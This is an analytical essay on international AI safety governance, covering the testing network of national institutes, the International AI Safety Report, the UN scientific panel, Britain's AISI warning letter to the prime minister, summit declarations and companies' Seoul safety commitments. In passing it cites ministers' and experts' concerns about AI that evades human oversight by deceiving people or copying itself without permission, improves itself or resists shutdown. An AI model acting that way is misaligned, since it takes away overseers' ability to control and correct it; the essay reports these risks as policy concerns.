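A developer may share material with two institutes that it would not want to give to ten institutes. Britain and the United States signed an agreement on AI safety testing in April 2024. That November, their institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The Network's first two exercises, by contrast, used models that anyone could already download.

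The British and American institutes have also written a joint paper on how to analyse test records, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators to it for more detail. Work by two institutes can therefore benefit the network's other eight members, if the two are free to publish it. That is now less certain, because in June 2026 the White House stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of models.

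Britain also made an agreement with Australia in 2026, after the two countries had worked together on the cyber tests of 2025. The agreement would be most useful if it let Australian testers repeat AISI's work on unreleased models, because an independent team might notice a mistake like the one in Singapore's maths test before a minister relied on the result. But AISI can't make a developer give a second institute access, and a company in a hurry to launch may not want to.

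### Who is missing

China is the most important country outside the Network. India has an institute but isn't a member, although the Network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs.

Network members don't need China's permission to test Chinese open-weight models, and AISI has already tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Getting Chinese officials to accept the results is harder. They had no part in designing the tests, and NIST says the American centre uses its place in the Network to counter authoritarian influence. Chinese experts could repeat a test if the Network published enough detail, but that would not replace agreeing on the method beforehand.

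The absence of most developing countries also makes the tests worse. Canada's institute handled Telugu, a South Indian language, in the language exercise, and Vij and colleagues acknowledge that a single native speaker assessed all the answers. For Cantonese, Canadian testers used the legal and cultural viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts made no sense as tests of misuse. T. S. Eliot's poems, for example, have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. India's institute could presumably recruit more Telugu speakers, and would know better which requests are illegal in India.

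## How do research findings reach the leaders at a summit?

Leaders at a summit don't read test results themselves, so they rely on summaries of the research. These may come from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel at the United Nations, or a national institute that advises its own government. A national institute can give its view in a day, while the international report and the UN panel take months. But foreign governments have less reason to trust a national institute's advice, such as what British officials write for their own prime minister.

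| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | AISI's letter to the prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair, Yoshua Bengio | The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | AISI's directors wrote it |
| Who decides the wording | The chair and the writers | The panel | AISI |
| States involved | 29 nominated advisers for the 2026 edition | All 193 UN members received the first report | Britain |
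| Latest publication | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| First official use | New Delhi summit, 13 days later | UN dialogue in Geneva, five days later | Parliamentary committee, the same day |

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to develop a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an international report. Britain commissioned the report and, according to the UK government, will keep providing the staff who organise it until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. For the 2026 edition, AISI supplied nine of these staff and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, supplied five. Britain therefore bears much of the administrative cost. It also owns the copyright but doesn't control the report's wording.

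The rules for the first edition are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe how their team reviewed the second. In outline:

1. The chair decides what the report will cover and chooses the writers, of whom the 2026 edition had more than 30.
2. Governments and three international organisations nominate the advisory panel.
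3. Outside specialists review early drafts.
4. The advisory panel, a group of senior scientists, companies and civil society organisations comment on a combined draft.
5. The writers adopt the comments they consider appropriate.
6. If panel members still disagree, the chair decides. A member who objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio makes the final decisions. For the 2026 edition, he shared control of the content with the writers but kept ultimate responsibility for it.

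Some national nominees are much closer to their governments than others. For the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group, and the EU chose an official from its own AI Office.

The British government says that industry leaders commented on the draft of that edition and that the writers made changes "where needed". Its claim on the same page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" is therefore too strong, and it would be more accurate to say that no company or government had a veto. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition.

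Governments have no veto over the report, which makes it more independent but gives it less authority. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings, and the writers are not allowed to recommend policies. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, and it is missing from the list of nominating countries, which includes China. Its absence weakens the report more than any other country's would, because most of the leading developers are American.

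### Five publications for three summits

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The rules called for a fuller version by the end of that year, but it came out a month late, just before the Paris summit.

AI was changing too quickly for one report a year, so Bengio's team published two short updates in autumn 2025. *Capabilities and Risk Implications* came out in October and *Technical Safeguards and Risk Management* in November. Neither was timed for an AI summit, since there was none that autumn.

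The team narrowed the second full report, published in February 2026, to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered, and left such wider concerns to other assessments, including the UN panel's. Ministers from Britain and India, the host of the next summit, each wrote a foreword.

The writers used evidence published before December 2025, so their report includes none of AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra.

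### Can anyone trace a finding into a summit text?

AISI's research on persuasion shows how a government-funded finding can enter the report. Kobi Hackenburg, who led AISI's study in *Science* of what makes conversational AI persuasive, was also an informal reviewer of the 2026 report. In their summary, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conclude that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that people already use AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely. The summary doesn't name the studies behind these conclusions, so a minister who reads only the summary can't tell how much comes from AISI's work.

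It is harder to show that the report then changed what governments signed. For example, governments had already mentioned "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, before Bengio's team had written anything. The team later discussed loss of control in the interim report, and a few days after that, ministers in Seoul warned about models that might evade human oversight. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite the Bletchley Declaration when they explain their choice of subject, so some of the influence went from the summit to the report.

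The 2024 rules give the report no formal role in drafting a summit declaration. Diplomats can use as much or as little of it as they like.

Ministers also use the report at home. In a letter to Parliament about AISI, Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the 2025 edition for the point that risks could come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The citation helped him justify an institute he had just told to concentrate on security. The letter is better evidence of the report's influence than a general phrase in a declaration, because Kyle named his source and explained what he took from it.

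### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a wider membership and a formal mandate from governments. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which also sets its rules.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

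Each year the panel must summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what to do. It is not allowed to cover military AI, which is a serious gap because armed forces are obvious customers for systems that can break into computer networks.

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to the Philippine news outlet Inquirer. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026. Their term began on 12 February, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

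The United States objected that the selection was "nontransparent" and refused to give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about selection has some merit, since outsiders can't easily check why these 40 people were chosen over the other 2,560, although the resolution required published criteria and an open call. The complaint about authority is weaker, because the panel can't make rules or even recommend them.

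Governments wanted the UN to give its AI panel administrative support and leave the content to the experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so they left the panel's procedures undefined. Its funding is also uncertain. The resolution directs the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invites states, foundations and companies to contribute. Contributions must be public, so readers could at least see whether an AI developer was helping to pay for an assessment of its own industry.

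The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities. The panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. It also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models.

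Panel co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This rule makes the findings harder to dismiss but delays warnings based on new or disputed evidence. Both the panel and Bengio's team describe the resulting dilemma, in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

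The other co-chair, Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. He is an obvious choice for both jobs, and neither document is his work alone. But because he helped lead both, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between documents with different leaders. His role in AISI's Alignment Project also ties him to one of the institutes whose work he has to assess.

The UN panel presented its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a new annual UN meeting open to all member states. Company executives sometimes reach leaders more directly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the G7, a group of large advanced economies, invited the heads of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at its summit in Évian, within about six weeks of the UN meeting. The panel's next report is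 due for a dialogue in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva AI summit and six months before the Manchester G20. That gives negotiators time to use it if their governments want to.

### Should governments approve every line?

Governments have much more control over the main reports on climate change. Scientists for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) write a long assessment and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the scientists present, and keep only the sentences on which they reach consensus.

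The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration for its principles for the AI report but left out this approval step. The UN resolution also omits it.

The main argument for having governments approve the findings is that they would find it harder to reject them later. Delegates would also have to read the text closely, and their questions could expose vague wording. A small country that has never tested a frontier model could question the scientists directly, instead of receiving a finished report a few days before a meeting.

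But governments can also use approval to remove useful information. In 2014, they cut figures from an IPCC summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the longer report. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so line-by-line approval would give those two governments a veto over sentences about their own industries. The United States has already declined to back a report that didn't need its approval, and it might have blocked the whole summary if approval had been required.

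Approval doesn't guarantee later agreement either. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have welcomed the report.

Delay is an even bigger problem for AI. The International AI Safety Report was already two months behind the evidence when it came out, even though governments had not negotiated it. With another few months of diplomatic drafting, leaders could end up approving a description of models that developers had already replaced.

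Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a compromise in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). An advisory council could amend the report if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would aim to approve the final text by consensus, but a two-thirds vote would be enough. This would stop one country from blocking a finding, but it would also let a two-thirds majority rewrite a scientific statement for political reasons, and an outvoted superpower could still ignore the result.

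Line-by-line approval makes more sense for statements that will still be true in a few years, such as those about what makes an evaluation sound. The Network's members have already agreed on eight such principles. Scientists should keep control of findings about what the newest models can do, because governments would take too long to approve them and some would have an interest in weakening them.

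### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers can also agree on a text among themselves. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference of AI safety researchers, who produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Consensus sorts research problems into three groups: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems once they are in use.

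The Singapore Consensus is a list of research that its participants think is worth doing, so it is more useful to an agency that awards grants than to a leader deciding on a rule. Despite its diplomatic name, no state signed it. Researchers from rival countries can agree to study how to monitor an AI agent without agreeing on who should regulate it.

Some people work on more than one of the documents. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025) lists Hempleman, the international lead of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, as a contributor to the conference. This overlap helps ideas spread between groups, but it also means that several separate documents may reflect the views of a fairly small community.

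### AISI's letter to Andy Burnham

A national institute can reach its own country's leader without an international drafting process. AISI's directors sent the prime minister a warning dated 29 November 2026, and AISI published it the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

According to The Straits Times, the directors said that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which has brought self-improvement without human involvement much closer. They also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors said they believed that AI capabilities could therefore, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that they remained "highly uncertain".

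The claim about safety techniques is the best supported. Bengio's team had also found significant limitations in technical safeguards, and the UN panel had reached a similar conclusion in July. The claim about losing control is a forecast that depends on how quickly AI speeds up AI research and whether safety methods improve at the same time. Nobody can reliably predict either.

The letter also shows how quickly expert opinion had changed. In February, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. They considered a dramatic acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research, one of several plausible paths to 2030. Nine months later, AISI's directors thought the trend was already visible.

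Burnham used the letter within a day of its date. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. On Monday he quoted AISI's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for the Manchester Compact. Governments don't usually prepare announcements like these overnight, so the letter probably helped him justify plans he already had.

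Not every account conveyed AISI's uncertainty. Burnham read AISI's "highly uncertain" to the MPs, and AP reported that the institute was not sure. But 10 Downing Street left the phrase out of its press release and quoted Burnham's warning of "a dangerous tipping point" instead. A foreign official who read only the release would have thought the British government more confident than its own experts were.

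Burnham also mentioned a recent cyber attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, in which he said the attackers used AI. The attack may be a good reason to improve the government's defences, but it isn't evidence that AI can improve itself or escape control, because people can use today's models this way while remaining fully in charge of them.

AISI's closeness to ministers makes it fast but raises doubts about its independence. It is part of a government department, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and Burnham decided when the public would see the letter. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

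The warning could still be right, and the directors didn't give ministers the more certain conclusion they would probably have preferred. But other G20 governments can't be expected to accept a forecast just because Britain's prime minister finds it convincing. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which may persuade them more than the letter does if their own specialists can examine and dispute the evidence.

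## What have governments and companies promised at the summits, and have they kept it?

Governments have kept most of the promises they made at AI summits to study the risks together. Companies made a harder promise in Seoul in May 2024, to say in advance what would make them stop developing a model, and most have not fully kept it.

### What governments signed at Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed mainly to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, develop domestic policies to address them, and support an international network of safety researchers. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists every country represented at the summit. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

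The promise about domestic policy is the loosest because the governments added that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Either a strict law or a voluntary code would satisfy it. The promise about research was more concrete and led to the International AI Safety Report.

On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed safety testing with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. Four major developers agreed during the summit to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico found that three of the four had not yet given AISI pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access improved later that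 year.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They supported creating or expanding safety institutes and research programmes, and in an annex they said they aimed to link these in a network. They also intended to use the International AI Safety Report to guide their policies "where appropriate". The texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

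A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail. They planned to share test datasets and work together on testing guidelines. They also hoped to propose shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but governments have still not agreed on any. The ministers welcomed further editions of Bengio's report.

China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* praises China's engagement but doesn't explain why China didn't sign. Brazil and Ireland, which were both at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories, so a country's absence from it doesn't always mean the country disagreed.

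### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

Sixty national governments, including China's, signed the Paris statement of February 2025, along with the EU and the African Union, according to the Law Gazette. They committed to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, as reported in Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). They also noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time. A promise to be inclusive is so broad that it would be hard to prove a government had broken it.

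Britain said it agreed with much of the text. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity and security", and denied that the decision not to sign was linked to the American refusal. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cyber security.

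Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it difficult to tell what the British government disagreed with in the declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the refusal to sign damaged Britain's credibility.

Britain's concern about security was probably genuine, since it put the word into AISI's name three days later. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on global governance and doesn't mention national security. If those gaps justified its refusal in Paris, it should have refused in New Delhi too.

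The United States gave no official reasons. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. He told the other leaders that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) summarises the speech as putting innovation above regulation and international accords. Vance also said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator).

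Vance also warned that countries relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states would be chaining themselves to a "master" that wanted to seize their information infrastructure, DW reports. Despite this warning, the United States signed a text alongside China in New Delhi.

### What changed in New Delhi

The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine, but not Nigeria or Türkiye, which were at Bletchley. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 shortly after the summit, so a few probably joined later.

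These governments could agree because the declaration requires so little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". The signatories mostly "take note" of projects that others may join, such as a collection of successful uses of AI, a guide to training workers and a network of scientific institutions. The project closest to safety research is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

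Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), but the summit's declaration doesn't mention it. Ministers in Seoul had at least noted an interim version and asked for the next one. The signatories in New Delhi wrote only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important.

The day before the text came out, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Brookings suggests that the American endorsement may still show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but the endorsement is weak evidence for it because the United States gave up nothing by signing.

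### Did other subjects crowd out safety?

Safety has almost disappeared from the summit declarations, and some governments wanted that. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The summits have also grown from a closed meeting about risks at Bletchley to an event in India that let in 300,000 people and that Brookings found "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

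According to Fortune, the week in New Delhi brought a lot of investment but few binding commitments, and some people who had hoped for a real change in how the world governs AI left with mixed feelings. If the summit text leaves out safety and leaders make no specific promise about it, researchers and journalists can't hold them to one at the next summit.

Defenders of the change want different things. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting European-style precaution and favouring innovation without prior permission. Many developing countries are concerned about access. According to Brookings, much of the world wants to use AI and fears that economic barriers, regulations or badly adapted systems will exclude it. A government whose citizens can't use AI in their own language has little reason to attend a summit about the dangers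 of models it will never build.

There was also a diplomatic case for widening the agenda. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute thought it was good for the world for people not to see AI only as a race between the United States and China, and he credited India with rejecting that view, according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*.

This is a good reason to add subjects, but not to remove safety. Ministers in Seoul covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in one statement and still described specific dangers, including AI that helps people make biological weapons and AI that copies itself without permission. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed it, so developing countries were willing to discuss frontier risks alongside their own priorities. Getting the United States to sign after 2024 was probably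 harder, because its new government objected to safety as a subject.

The summits' change of subject has done less harm to the research, which the Network and Bengio's team have continued.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. The total had reached twenty by 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

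Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the French summit, which gave it about nine months. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In outline, a company has to:

1. Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explain how it chose them and give specific examples.
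3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Give named roles inside the company responsibility for all this, with enough resources.
6. Report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them.

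Item 4 is the most demanding, because it could force a company to give up its most valuable product. But each company sets its own thresholds. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but they don't have to follow it. A company could therefore keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model ever reached it.

Companies may also hold back details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. The first exception is sensible, since fully describing a model's weaknesses would help attackers. The second is easier to abuse, because the company itself weighs the public benefit against its interest in secrecy. Finally, companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain what they changed and why.

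Some supporters of the commitments wanted them to lead to laws. In the British government's announcement, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, also hoped the commitments would prepare the ground for national regulation.

### How many companies published a framework?

Around the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies with published policies. xAI's policy was still a draft. Inflection AI and 01.AI were among the signatories that had not published one.

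The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test, checking whether each of the sixteen original signatories had kept every part of the promise. It concluded on 19 February 2025 that most had not. It counted Meta as a failure even though Meta had published a framework, because under this test a company could meet the deadline and still fail by leaving out something it had promised to include.

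By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five from other countries.

The number depends on what counts as a framework. METR (2025) noted that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. If both are among the eight, as seems likely, counting those documents as frameworks leaves six companies without one. Some of the six might argue that they don't build frontier models, the only models the commitments cover, but they could have said so in a short public statement.

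### What do the frameworks commit companies to?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The study came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria, based mainly on practice in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework on every criterion and published the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

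Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

| What the criteria cover | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards, and whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
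| Analysis: setting limits and measuring risk against them | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most easily on governance, because other industries have already worked out how to do it. One criterion is whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with mature safety practice in other industries, which is much more demanding than what the companies signed in Seoul, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. They also scored what the documents contain, not what the companies do, so a careless company with a long document might score better than a careful one with a short document.

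In Seoul, the companies agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure severity. In their frameworks, companies also tend to write that they "may consider" a pause, and they often leave unclear who would make the final decision, so an outsider can't predict when a company would stop.

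Companies did much better in a study of the pledges they made to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that the six highest-ranked companies, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, each scored at least 66%. This doesn't contradict the frameworks' lower scores, because the studies measured different promises against different standards. Loose promises, like some of those to the White House, are also easier to keep.

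Even a good framework is only useful if the company follows it, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether it does. It recommends that companies pay independent reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42 had promised to do so. A company that chooses and pays its reviewer could pick a lenient one, but a review would still be better than relying on the company's word.

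### The companies that weakened their promise to stop

In February 2026, less than three months after coming first in the SaferAI study, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

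In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

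The index covers far more than safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that an earlier edition used 33 indicators in six areas. In the July edition, Anthropic again came first, but with only a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its grade isn't evidence that it broke them.

There is a serious argument for making a pause depend on competitors. If the most careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But every leading company can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had warned that several companies already measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

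The new policy is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below their thresholds, and they made no exception for companies that were behind a rival. Anthropic can reply that the commitments allow companies to revise their approach if they explain why, but that clause reads more naturally as permission to improve methods than to drop the central promise.

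### Which promises have they kept?

The table below sorts the main promises into three categories. "Kept and checkable" means an outsider can see the promised result. "Kept in form only" means the result exists but doesn't serve its purpose. "Not kept" means the deadline passed without a result, or whoever made the promise later withdrew or weakened it.

| Verdict | Promise | What to check | Result |
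|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and checkable | Build a shared scientific understanding (governments, Bletchley) | Can anyone read the report? | Yes: an interim report in 2024 and full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| Kept and checkable | Create a network of institutes (governments, Seoul) | Has the network published joint work? | Yes: three testing exercises and a guide for evaluators |
| Kept in form only | Publish a safety framework (12 companies, Seoul) | Can an outsider tell when the company would stop? | Usually not |
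| Kept in form only | Allow testing before release (developers, Bletchley) | Can outsiders confirm that institutes test each new frontier model? | No: access is irregular and often private |
| Not kept | Publish a safety framework (8 companies, Seoul) | Did the company publish one by February 2025? | No, and still not by November 2025 |
| Not kept | Stop if safeguards are inadequate (4 leading developers, Seoul) | Has the company kept its commitment to pause at full strength? | No: all four weakened or removed it |

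The verdict on testing before release is the most debatable. AISI has tested several important models before their release since April 2024, but outsiders can't tell how often developers refuse. If AISI published a list of the models it asked for and which of them it received, this promise could move to the first group.

The verdict on stopping can also be disputed, because a company can weaken its promise without releasing a dangerous model, and the four developers may have acted cautiously in every case so far. But governments wanted the promise to hold when caution becomes expensive, and a company that revises it before then has removed most of its value.

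Governments have a better record of keeping their promises than companies, partly because they promised easier things. Producing a report costs a few million pounds at most and threatens nobody's business, while a company that stops developing a model may lose customers to a rival.

Most of what governments signed in Paris and New Delhi doesn't fit into any of the groups, because a government that only takes note of a voluntary project hasn't promised anything. The Trusted AI Commons is a partial exception, because by the Geneva summit in June 2027 anyone should be able to check whether it contains useful safety tests and whether institutes are using them.

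## Why is there no agreed level of risk at which developers must stop?

Researchers can't yet measure a model's danger well enough to say when it has passed a given level, and governments disagree about whether to set a limit before researchers can do this. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers planned to work on shared risk thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They have not agreed on any since.

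### What became of the Seoul pledge

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to identify the points at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Their two examples of dangerous abilities were meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025.

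Ministers only hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds to consider, a weaker pledge than the UK government's announcement that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The thresholds would not have made anyone stop, because a developer with good enough safeguards could have continued. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, expected companies to set the levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". Nine of the twelve leading companies have since set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

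The Paris summit ended without a shared threshold. Six months later, a team that included OECD staff published *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. On a scale from −2 to 2, the experts most strongly supported making thresholds verifiable by outsiders (1.56) and most strongly rejected letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43), which is roughly what the Seoul commitments allow.

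The experts were less united about stopping. The proposal to use capability thresholds to decide whether a developer should pause divided them more than all but one other statement. Private-sector experts leaned slightly against using training compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, so real support could be lower.

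Since then, several groups have called for thresholds without proposing numbers. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They wanted governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, according to Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту*. Their examples included AI that launches nuclear weapons and AI that people can't shut down, but they left the wording to states.

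A year later, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, proposed a UN institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders didn't specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France weren't among the signatories.

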